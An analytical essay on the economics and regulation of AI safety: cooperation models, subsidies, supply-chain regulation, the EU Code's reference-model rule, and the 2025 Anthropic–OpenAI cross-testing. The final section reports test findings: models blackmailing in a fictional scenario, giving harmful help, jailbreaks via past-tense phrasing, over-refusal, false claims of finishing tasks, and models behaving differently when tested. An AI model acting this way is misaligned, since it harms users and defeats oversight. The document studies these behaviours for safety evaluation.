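In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, argue that customers, courts and regulators seem to give AI companies weaker reasons to make safe products than they give companies in other industries, and that competition can weaken those reasons further.

Their formal model has two companies, each of which either develops responsibly or does not. Each company's payoff is *a* if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if only its rival is careful, and *d* if neither is. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p* should be careful too if

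*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

The companies have a collective action problem if both would prefer *a* to *d* but neither finds it rational to be careful.

With *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 3 and *d* = 2, the condition becomes 4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so a company must be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be careful. If being careful alone is less damaging, so that *b* = 1, the threshold falls to one-half. But if the company can gain more by exploiting a careful rival, so that *c* = 5 while *b* = 0, no level of confidence is enough.

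The inequality gives the five conditions that Askell and colleagues think make cooperation more likely: more trust, a larger gain when both are careful, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival, and a larger loss when both are careless. Fines for unsafe products lower *c* and *d*, while customers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*. Repeated dealings also help, because a company can punish a rival that cheats. Cooperation is harder for two close front-runners, since each could take the lead by being less careful.

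The argument holds only if being first brings at least a moderate advantage. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that there may be none, because a company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases, not a forecast. They also treat care as all or nothing and assume that each company can see what the other does, and the second assumption is doubtful for internal safety testing.

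### Why helping the more careful developer can backfire

If some developers care more about safety than others, a government might try to help the careful ones win. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines a version of this policy that changes the price developers pay for compute (computing power).

All developers simultaneously buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case nobody gets it and each developer loses *d*. Everyone also pays for their compute. In the main version any developer can cause the disaster, and in another version only the winner can.

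The production rules are

performance = *B* × (performance compute)^*β*

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*),

where safety means the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* how quickly extra compute pays off. The important quantity is *θ*, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

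If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*). With *α* = *β* = 0.5, safety rises by 19% if *θ* is 0.5 but falls by 29% if *θ* is 2. Cheaper compute for everyone can therefore make disaster more or less likely. Jensen and colleagues found that, among identical developers, it lowers the risk when *θ* is below *α*/*β* and raises it when *θ* is above *α*/*β*.

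Subsidising only the more careful developer also has an uncertain effect. In one example, a disaster would be twice as bad for one developer as for the other, and the subsidy halved the compute price for one of them. Subsidising the less careful developer, which had less to lose, led to greater safety at every value of *θ* shown. A subsidy for the careful developer puts pressure on its rival, which reduces its safety work to keep up. The careful developer's extra safety work may not make up for this. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy, its lead lets it relax a little, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to catch up.

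In another example, safety work was ten times as productive and performance work half as productive. Subsidizing the careful developer then worked better when *θ* was high enough. Jensen and colleagues also tried defining the careful developer as the one that thinks safety is harder to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost trivial to achieve, it is better to help the careful developer. If their beliefs differ only modestly, helping the careful developer is not necessarily better.

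A big enough subsidy to either developer makes disaster very unlikely, because the other can no longer compete and the subsidised one can spend freely on safety. But this result assumes a fixed prize. A developer that values greater performance for its own sake would have less reason to slow down. The model also excludes developers that care only about safety, so it is weak evidence against supporting, for example, a non-profit with no interest in winning. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at selected values instead of proving them. They show that a sensible-sounding subsidy can fail, but not how often it would.

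### When a weak duty shifts the work

A company can leave safety work to another company in its supply chain even if they are not rivals. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a *generalist*, which develops a general-purpose model, and a *specialist*, which adapts it for a particular use such as medical screening.

A regulator first sets a minimum safety level for the generalist company, the specialist company, or both. The two companies then agree how to split the revenue. The generalist builds the model to some level of safety, and the specialist raises that safety to a final level. Either company can walk away, in which case both get nothing.

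In the simplest version, safety is the only thing that customers value, so revenue equals the final safety level. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, which makes every further improvement more expensive than the last. If the generalist builds safety *g*, the final level is *t* and the companies split revenue equally, their payoffs are

generalist: *t*/2 − *g*²

specialist: *t*/2 − (*t* − *g*)².

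With no rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its half of the extra revenue. Each stops at 0.25, so the final level is 0.50 and each company gets 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.40, below its current 0.50. The generalist can now build no safety and leave the specialist to choose between adding the full 0.40 and walking away. Adding it costs the specialist 0.16 and brings in 0.20, so it complies and keeps 0.04. The generalist gets 0.20 without spending anything on safety, up from 0.1875 before the rule. The rule was meant to raise safety but lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40.

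The formulas of Laufer and colleagues give the following results if the revenue split stays equal:

| Minimum safety level | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 for specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 for specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
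| 0.49 for specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 for specialist | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 1.00 for specialist | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 for generalist, 1.00 for specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

At 0.30 the rule has no effect, because the generalist would earn only 0.15 by leaving everything to the specialist. Between 0.375 and 0.50 the rule lowers safety. Above 0.50 it raises safety, but the generalist does only enough to keep the specialist from withdrawing, and the specialist is left with nothing.

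In the paper's example, the minimum is 0.49, and the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined payoff. Final safety falls only slightly, from 0.50 to 0.49. The generalist's share of revenue rises from half to about 88%, and its payoff roughly doubles to 0.370, while the specialist's profit falls to zero.

With duties on both companies (the last row of the table), safety doubles and each company earns a third more than with no rule. The companies could not achieve this through a promise alone. If the generalist built 0.50 and trusted the specialist to do the same, the specialist would earn most by adding only 0.25. The generalist would then get 0.375 − 0.25 = 0.125, less than with no agreement. The rule makes the promise credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask to be regulated.

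Laufer and colleagues prove that some safety minimum just below the unregulated level backfires whenever costs have this squared form and both companies get part of the revenue. The range of harmful minimums narrows as the specialist's share grows. They also solve nearly 50,000 cases in which customers value performance as well as safety, and again find that the rule backfires when it is weak and falls mainly on the specialist.

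The result is strong within the model, but the generalist's power comes from the model's assumptions. The generalist moves first and secures its share of revenue before doing any safety work. The specialist can't switch to a safer model from another supplier or demand a better price when it sees how little safety work the generalist has done.

### When several companies build on one model

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to invest in safety before it bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers. In the main version, the firms bear all the losses from accidents, such as fines and damaged reputation. Investing in safety means collecting data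 for further training, which lowers the chance of an accident with diminishing returns.

The provider's safety work helps every firm, while a firm's own work helps only that firm. When the provider does more, each firm does less, but total safety never falls. If a firm wants a safety level worth 100 units of its own data and the provider's training is worth 30, the firm adds 70 units of its own. If the provider's training is worth 120, the firm adds nothing.

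Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. For example, suppose that five firms sell moderately similar products (a substitutability of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), that the accident cost is inversely proportional to the amount of safety data, and that the provider does little. Under Tsoy's formulas, each firm's safety level is then about 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit.

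More competition does not always make products safer. Under the same assumptions, a market with five firms has a safety level about 17% lower than one with two, because each firm sells less and so gains less from preventing accidents. With many firms, the provider may invest enough to reverse the decline.

The provider has the opposite problem because it pays for safety work before negotiating its fee and then captures only part of what the work is worth to the firms. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a fixed subscription, and needs four times as much data to double the benefit to its customers. If the firms still do some of their own training, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they negotiate separately and so have no way to do this.

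Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards do not backfire. A minimum below the level that firms already choose changes nothing, and a higher one never makes the provider invest less. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result to their simplified costs and their lack of an explicit model of competition and bargaining. The timing of payment probably matters most. In Tsoy's model, a provider that neglects safety leaves its customers with more work and so has to accept a lower fee, whereas the generalist in Laufer and colleagues' model has already fixed its share and does not face that penalty.

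Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. Dividing existing liability between the provider and the firms does not change how much they invest, because the provider passes its share on through higher fees. Adding new liability can raise investment, but it also makes the business less profitable. If most of the new cost is unavoidable however careful the companies are, investment falls.

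Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so these results concern lower-impact errors, such as a chatbot's bad legal advice. Tsoy also assumes that the firms are alike, that AI changes their costs only slightly, and that regulators enforce rules perfectly. The results give little guidance on a model that could help somebody attack a power grid, where the victims may have no dealings with the provider or its customers.

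### Where the models disagree, and what has been measured

Researchers draw conflicting conclusions about openness from these models. Armstrong and colleagues warn that teams take more risks when they know more about each other, while Askell and colleagues want companies to be transparent so that they can trust one another. Part of the conflict disappears if developers share evidence of their precautions but not of how close they are to a breakthrough. Some of it remains because a 2022 working paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk. The exception was a highly rivalrous race in which cutting corners almost guarantees victory.

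The models also differ on competition. In the race models, close rivals are dangerous because safety slows a developer down. In Tsoy's model, safety makes a firm's product cheaper to run, so rivalry pushes firms to invest more in it than is best for the industry as a whole. Both effects could occur in one company, which may compete to prevent errors that annoy its customers while neglecting tests for harm to strangers.

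The answers therefore depend heavily on how much safety work slows a developer down and how much of the harm the developer would bear. These models assume both quantities instead of estimating them from developers' records. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpful and harmless language models improve similarly with size. This is some evidence against a steep trade-off, but it covers only one kind of safety in models much weaker than today's. Anthropic's six-week delay is a more recent data point, but it doesn't show how much ground the company lost to rivals.

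A developer's share of the harm is an assumption in each model. Jensen and colleagues choose a value for the harm a disaster would do to each developer, the main version of Tsoy's model assigns all accident costs to the downstream firms, and in Laufer and colleagues' model the companies care about safety only because it brings in revenue. Developers could at least record how much compute and calendar time each release spends on safety, which would help to estimate how much safety work slows them down. Their share of the harm will be harder to estimate while it is unclear when courts would hold them liable.

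## Relying on an earlier model's assessment under the EU Code of Practice

None of these formal models covers the common situation in which a developer's new AI model differs little from one that somebody has already assessed. Appendix 2 of the safety chapter in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the clearest written rule on what the developer may then leave out.

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, requires developers to assess and reduce the "systemic risk" of their most capable general-purpose models, meaning the risk of large-scale harm. Whether this duty covers a model depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train it. The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission's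 web page hosting the official text, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

For companies that sign the Code, the European Commission has said it will focus on checking whether they follow it. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show in some other way that they meet them. The Code also informs how the Commission judges these alternatives, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a set of recommendations from the research organisation GovAI.

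### Which earlier models count

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a full assessment that a developer must complete before putting a model on the EU market. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. The identified risks must always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models.

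An earlier model can serve as a *safe reference model* for one of these risks if it passes three tests:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the full assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The developer that wants to rely on it has "sufficient visibility" into it, including its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
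- There is no other good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

The Code presumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into the reference model if it built that model itself, or if it has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment of that model, including the model's parameters (weights).

The new model must then meet three more conditions to qualify as *similarly safe or safer* than the reference. First, after looking for risks in the usual way, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the new model could cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference on any relevant "light-weight" benchmark (a quick standard test), though the developer may ignore differences within a negligible margin of error and small capability gains that don't materially increase the risk. Third, the developer must know of no difference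 between the models that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and have no other reason to think it is greater.

A developer that is unsure about the scores, the differences or its view of the reference has to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin". The Code gives no figure for this.

These tests all apply to one risk at a time, so a new model could count as similarly safe for biological weapons and still need a full outside evaluation for cyberattacks. The tests also compare specific versions of models. Even with an accepted assessment, Claude Fable 5.2 would not be a suitable reference for Claude Mythos 5.2, the less restricted version of the same model, because the missing safeguards are a known difference that could raise the risk.

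### What the developer may skip

If the new model qualifies, four duties fall away:

- Outside evaluators don't have to test the model for that risk before release. Appendix 3.5 normally requires this in addition to the developer's own tests.
- After release, the developer doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to study that risk. This access would normally cover the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning that the models write out before answering.
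- The developer doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated Model Report every six months, as it otherwise must for its most capable models. For this exemption, the new model has to qualify for every systemic risk the developer has identified.
- The developer doesn't have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it doesn't have to publish a summary of its general safety policy either.

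The developer must still do most of its own work, including testing the model, estimating the risks, providing safeguards, monitoring use after release and reporting serious incidents. It must also justify in the Model Report why both the reference model and the new model pass their tests. Samwald and colleagues mention "reduced" parts of the assessment, and one recital (an introductory paragraph that guides how to read the Code) allows developers to match their scrutiny to the risk. A developer could use these passages to argue for lighter internal testing, but outside evaluation is the only part of the pre-release assessment that the Code expressly waives.

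Relying on an earlier assessment can still save a lot of testing time. The Code treats at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Suppose a developer releases a flagship model and two smaller versions in a year, and a separate outside team spends 20 days on each of the four standard risks for each model. That takes 3 × 4 × 20 = 240 team-days. If both smaller versions qualify for all four risks, only the flagship needs outside testing, which takes 80 team-days. The other 160 team-days could go to models that nobody has examined.

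Appendix 3.5 has one other exemption, for a developer that searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds none. The developer must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if a serious incident shows that its risks were greater than its developer thought. Any developer relying on it then has six months to find another suitable reference model or do everything it had skipped. If that developer concludes that its own model's risks are unacceptable, it must restrict or withdraw the model, or improve the safeguards, without waiting for the six months to end. Otherwise the model may stay on sale during that time without an outside evaluation. Some delay is reasonable because evaluations take time to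 arrange, but six months is long in an industry whose leading companies are often only a few months ahead of one another.

### One new model, three possible references

A hypothetical developer, Larch, wants to release a small, cheap model, Larch Small, as a paid online service without an outside evaluation for cyberattacks. Larch Small solves 60%, 48% and 33% of the tasks on three light benchmarks. Each of Larch's three candidate reference models scores 62%, 48% and 35%, so the benchmarks favour none of them. The candidates differ in how much Larch can find out about them.

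| | Larch's own larger model | A rival's closed model | A rival's open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can Larch run the benchmarks? | Yes | Yes, as a customer, with the rival's filters on | Yes, on its own computers |
| Does Larch have the parameters? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Does Larch know how the model was trained and tested? | Yes | Only what the rival discloses | Only what the rival discloses |
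| Does the Code presume sufficient visibility? | Yes | No | Only if the rival has disclosed enough |

#### Larch's own model

Larch Large went through the full assessment in the spring, outside evaluators tested it, and the AI Office has its Model Report. It therefore easily qualifies as the reference model, and Larch Small scores no higher than it on any benchmark.

Larch still has to consider how the models differ. A model that is cheaper to run can pose more risk even if each attempt at an attack is less likely to succeed. Suppose Larch Large succeeds in 5% of attempts at a certain attack, while Larch Small succeeds in 4% but costs a tenth as much to run. An attacker who can afford one attempt with Larch Large can afford ten with Larch Small. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The Code lists scalability among the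 possible sources of systemic risk, so Larch can't disregard this. Larch might still qualify if it limits how much each customer can do and can show that its monitoring stops repeated attempts.

Publishing Larch Small's weights would create a bigger problem because anyone could then run the model without filters. Larch Large is available only through a service that has them, so Larch could hardly claim to know of no difference that raises the risk.

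#### A rival's closed model

Larch has trouble getting the information it needs to compare its model with the rival's. It can buy access to the rival's model and run the benchmarks, but it can't inspect the parameters, and it knows little about the training or how robust the safeguards are. The AI Office has the rival's full Model Report but must keep it confidential. Larch may see a public summary, if there is one.

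The presumption of visibility doesn't apply, but Larch may still try to show that it knows enough about the rival's model from published results and its own tests. It would need a wide safety margin to account for everything it can't see, but two of Larch Small's scores are only two percentage points below the rival's. If the filters also block some of the benchmark tasks, the rival's scores will be too low, and Larch Small may fail the comparison even though it is the less capable model.

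The rival could solve the problem by giving Larch the missing information under a confidentiality agreement, but it has little reason to. The parameters are among its most valuable secrets, and Larch is a competitor that would save money by using them. The Code also requires the rival to keep a register of every place it stores unreleased parameters and to prevent unauthorised copying, so a copy at Larch would be one more to protect. Supervised access on the rival's own computers might be enough, but the rival would still be helping a competitor get to market.

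The assessment of a closed model is thus a club good that usually only the model's owner can use. Larch can't free-ride on it without the owner's help. The owner could sell that help, which might suit both companies if the fee were lower than the cost of an outside evaluation.

#### A rival's open-weight model

If the rival has published its model's parameters, Larch can run the model without filters, retrain it and study its internals. This is far more than a customer of a closed service can do. But the parameters alone don't guarantee the presumption, because a full assessment also requires information about training methods and data, which developers of open-weight models don't always release.

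The first test may be a bigger obstacle. A model released before 10 July 2025 passes, but a later one passes only if its developer has completed the full assessment under the Code and the AI Office has its Model Report. A developer that hasn't signed the Code may never have produced a Model Report. The open-weight models that are easiest to inspect may therefore be unusable as references because their developers haven't filed one.

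If the open-weight model does pass, Larch's release plan helps its case, because Larch Small will run behind filters and account checks that the open-weight model lacks. Larch's case is strongest if Larch Small is a lightly modified copy of the open-weight model, since the differences between them are then mostly Larch's own changes.

Under a separate and simpler exemption, the Code doesn't require a developer to protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Nobody needs to have assessed the downloadable model or found it safe. This is presumably because a thief gains little from stealing a model worse than one they could download. The exemption covers only security, so it would not exempt Larch from an outside evaluation.

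### Cooperation and smaller firms

The recital on cooperation looks more permissive than Appendix 2. The signatories recognise that assessing and reducing systemic risk takes a lot of time and money, and that working together can be more efficient, for example by sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure. The recital also mentions agreements to share information about risks, with protection for sensitive material. Larch and its rival could make such a deal, but the recital doesn't oblige the rival to do so.

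The law firm Paul, Weiss suggests that the Commission may be counting on this kind of cooperation to produce an industry consensus on the details of risk frameworks, which the final Code leaves fairly open. Agreeing on benchmarks for comparing models would be a useful start. GovAI finds biological-risk evaluations hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. A developer therefore can't safely compare its own score with a rival's published score, even when the two tests have the same name.

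Another recital calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies, including startups, to comply where this is proportionate. These companies must still test their models, but they may write less detailed Model Reports and can ask the AI Office for support or resources to arrange outside evaluations.

Appendix 2 is more useful to large, established developers. A company with ten assessed models has ten possible references that it knows thoroughly, while a startup releasing its first model must use a rival's model as its reference or do the full assessment. This is defensible on safety grounds, since nobody has yet examined the startup's work, but the main saving from avoiding duplicate tests goes to the companies that can best afford the tests.

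### Where the comparison can fail

#### Older references

Models released before July 2025 can be references even if nobody assessed them to the Code's standard. Claude Opus 4 meets this date condition because Anthropic released it in May 2025. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) that Anthropic took a precautionary approach because the model might have reached the company's threshold for biological risk.

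The other tests limit the harm. The reference is the version of Opus 4 with Anthropic's safeguards, so a less protected model would fail the comparison. Evidence that Opus 4's risks were unacceptable would disqualify it as a reference. A new flagship model would probably score far higher than anything from early 2025, so it couldn't use such a reference either. The date test is therefore mainly a concern for smaller models, which may have modest abilities but can be cheap and widely available.

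#### Light benchmarks

Equal scores on a short test are weak evidence of equal ability, even if both models get the same tasks. If two models each solve 50 of 100 benchmark tasks and the results are independent, the usual 95% margin of error for the difference between their true success rates is about 14 percentage points either way. With 1,000 tasks each, it is about 4 points. Giving both models the same tasks generally narrows the range. A sensible safety margin would therefore require a new model to score well below the reference on a short test, or to take a longer one.

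A benchmark can also be too easy to show that a new model is more capable than the reference model. No later model can beat GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, however much better it is at breaking into computer systems. The Code calls for benchmarks that are at least state of the art, which should exclude any that the reference model has already mastered. Contamination creates a similar problem by inflating the reference model's score, which makes the new model look safer by comparison.

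More tasks won't help if the model behaves differently during a test. The International AI Safety Report (2026) notes that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour. It also describes AI performance as "jagged", with capable systems failing at some seemingly simple tasks. Two models with the same average score could therefore have quite different strengths, and one of those strengths might matter a great deal to an attacker. The developer's own full tests may reveal such a difference, but the rule removes the outside team that might have caught what the developer missed.

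#### Many small increases

Suppose outside evaluators test a developer's first model, which scores 50% on a cyber benchmark. The second scores 52%, and the developer argues that the gain is too small to matter. The third scores 54%, and the developer makes the same argument by comparing it with the second. If this continues, the sixth model scores 60%, ten points above the only model outsiders have tested, even though each step was just two points.

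Appendix 2 doesn't expressly forbid such a chain. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a model that used the exemption from outside evaluation can still have done so. The AI Office could object that, under one of the recitals, every measure is to be interpreted in light of the Code's purpose, which is to control systemic risk. It would be simpler to compare each new model with the last one that outside evaluators tested. The sixth model would then be 10 points above its reference, which would make the developer's case much harder to argue.

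Risk can also build up when many companies release similar models at the same time. If ten models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is nearly 10%. The total risk grows even if each model is as safe as its reference model. The case for relying on a similar model is somewhat better for misuse than for accidents, because a criminal who already has one such model may gain little from a second.

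#### The developer as judge

The developer decides what it can reasonably foresee, which differences matter and how wide the margin should be, and it saves money if the answers are favourable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that companies still partly decide for themselves what "safe" means and when an evaluation is conclusive, without having to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public classification that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

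Appendix 2 is better than that in one respect, because a developer that relies on it must give the AI Office its reasons, though it need not make them public. Without an outside evaluation or a published summary, customers and rivals are unlikely to spot a poor comparison, so the AI Office is left to do nearly all the checking.

### Guidance and enforcement so far

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Since then, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It could therefore check by asking Larch for its benchmark results or by testing Larch Small itself.

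The Commission sent its first known large round of questions in late August. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It had not named the companies, and the requests don't imply that any of them broke the law. It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff to examine the answers closely. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reports criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

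Most published guidance covers other parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains how companies should divide responsibility for risk among their managers and staff. METR's draft framework has a section on similarly safe or safer models, but the framework is an unofficial template for companies to adapt.

The closest thing to an official signal concerns "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a company reserves the right to release a riskier model if rivals already offer comparably unsafe ones. The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories in July 2026. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the Office would accept them only in exceptional circumstances and under strict evidence and procedural requirements. Appendix 2 differs because its reference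 model must itself be acceptably safe. But the AI Office's caution suggests that a developer pointing to a rival's model should expect detailed questions.

No public decision interpreting Appendix 2 seems to have appeared by December 2026. That is weak evidence of how often developers use it, because they explain their reliance on a reference model in reports to the AI Office, and a model that qualifies doesn't need a public summary.

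## Rivals testing each other's models

Larch, the hypothetical developer, could learn little about its rival's closed model because the rival had no reason to help. OpenAI and Anthropic did help each other in June and early July 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their findings on 27 August.

### The exercise of summer 2025

Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, as well as its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies ran the same tests on their own models for comparison. Each used the other's public API, the interface through which outside software calls a model, and relaxed some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) warn in *Findings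 from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that many of Anthropic's results therefore won't apply to ChatGPT, which has extra instructions and filters.

Each company still knew its own models far better than its rival's. Anthropic couldn't see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it dropped the tests that depend on seeing it. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model at the time, because Anthropic's tools didn't work with that model.

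Anthropic wanted to know what harmful things the models might try if they had the chance. In its most laborious test, a version of Claude Opus 4 played the user, invented a setting such as a wealth management firm, and led the tested model through a long conversation. Claude then scored the transcript, usually without being told which model had produced it. The misuse scores were averages over about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

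GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worst on misuse. When their instructions encouraged it, they gave simulated users detailed help with making drugs and bombs or planning attacks, and a simple direct request was usually enough. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most cautious, though o3 also refused requests it should have accepted in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Sonnet 4. In a separate fictional scenario that gave models an opportunity for blackmail, o3 blackmailed in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models, so their figures aren't comparable with those for the others.

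OpenAI (2025) concentrated on four areas:

- Conflicting instructions. In one test, a model had to keep a password secret from a user who tried to trick it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100%.
- Jailbreaks. OpenAI put 60 forbidden questions to each model in about 20 variations. The Claude models were weakest against the past tense, for example when the user asked how people had promoted racism instead of how to promote it.
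- Factual errors. Without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's models answered far more of them and got more right, but also more wrong.
- Scheming, meaning that a model acts against its instructions or its user's interests and may lie about it. OpenAI ran each of 13 scenarios 100 times. In one of them, the model had an impossible programming task and could falsely claim to have finished it. There was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

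Neither company listed which findings were new. OpenAI credited Anthropic with covering areas outside OpenAI's usual tests, such as whistleblowing, where a model reports wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic saw this occasionally in every model, and slightly more often in Opus 4. OpenAI said Anthropic's results on misuse and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user too readily) broadly matched problems it was already working on. Anthropic said only that it had new evidence on matters such as robustness and instruction following. It was probably referring to the past-tense weakness and the very high refusal rate.

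The exercise seems to have confirmed existing findings more than it produced new ones. That confirmation has some value when the public otherwise has only a company's own word. However, the reports appeared after OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1, so the findings could improve later models but could not affect the release of the ones tested.

### What it cost, and whether it happened again

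Neither company published a figure for the cost. OpenAI found the tests "overall straightforward to run", while Bowman and colleagues wrote of a "substantial logistical investment". Both can be true, since running a test is easier than arranging access, learning how a rival's model behaves and checking the results together before publication. Computing time was probably the smaller part of the cost. In one of Anthropic's tests, a second automated auditor examined each of the six models 50 times. Each run took about half an hour, for a total of about 150 hours, but the runs can take place at the same time.

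Anthropic expected such close coordination to remain a small part of its testing, but the companies did consider doing it again, as The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed in September 2026. According to SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a Korean summary of that report, lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement earlier in the year, and both companies declined to comment. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* adds that the deal would cover only models already on sale, and that each company would promise not to keep the other's data.

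It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic signed the deal to test each other's models before OpenAI's security incidents in the summer. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, says they abandoned it, but he relies on a summary in a podcast, and the other accounts don't say this. Neither company seems to have published a second set of results.

### What a second tester adds

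Suppose a model has one serious flaw, and each test finds it with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Two tests both miss the flaw with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so at least one finds it with probability 0.84. With three tests, that probability rises to 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936.

Independence means that the second test is just as likely to find the flaw when the first has missed it. This is a strong assumption, because two companies may look for the same dangers, read the same papers and use similar automatic graders. If all the tests miss the same flaws, the probability stays at 0.6 however many tests there are.

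The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose a quarter of serious flaws can't be found by any test, and each test independently finds 80% of the rest. One test still finds 0.75 × 0.8 = 60% of all serious flaws, and two together find 0.75 × (1 − 0.2²) = 72%.

| Chance of finding the flaw | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.936 |
| A quarter of flaws invisible to all | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.744 |
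| Complete overlap | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Suppose finding the flaw is worth 100 and each test costs 10. A second test is worth 24 if it is independent of the first, 12 if a quarter of flaws are invisible, and nothing if the tests overlap completely, so in the second case it is only just worth running. A third test isn't worth running in any of these cases, since even an independent one is worth only 9.6. If the flaw could do ten times as much damage, a third test would be worth running in the first two cases, and a fourth only if the tests were independent. If there is only a one in ten chance that the model has a serious flaw, all these benefits shrink to a tenth.

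These benefits are shared by everybody, so the company whose model has the flaw gets only part of them. If it captures 30% of the benefit, a second independent test is worth 7.2 to it, so it will not pay 10 for the test or spend 10 testing its rival's model in exchange. If it captures half, the test is worth 12 to it and the swap makes sense. Neither partner can easily free-ride on the other, because each can refuse to test unless it gets a test back, but other developers can read the published results without testing anybody.

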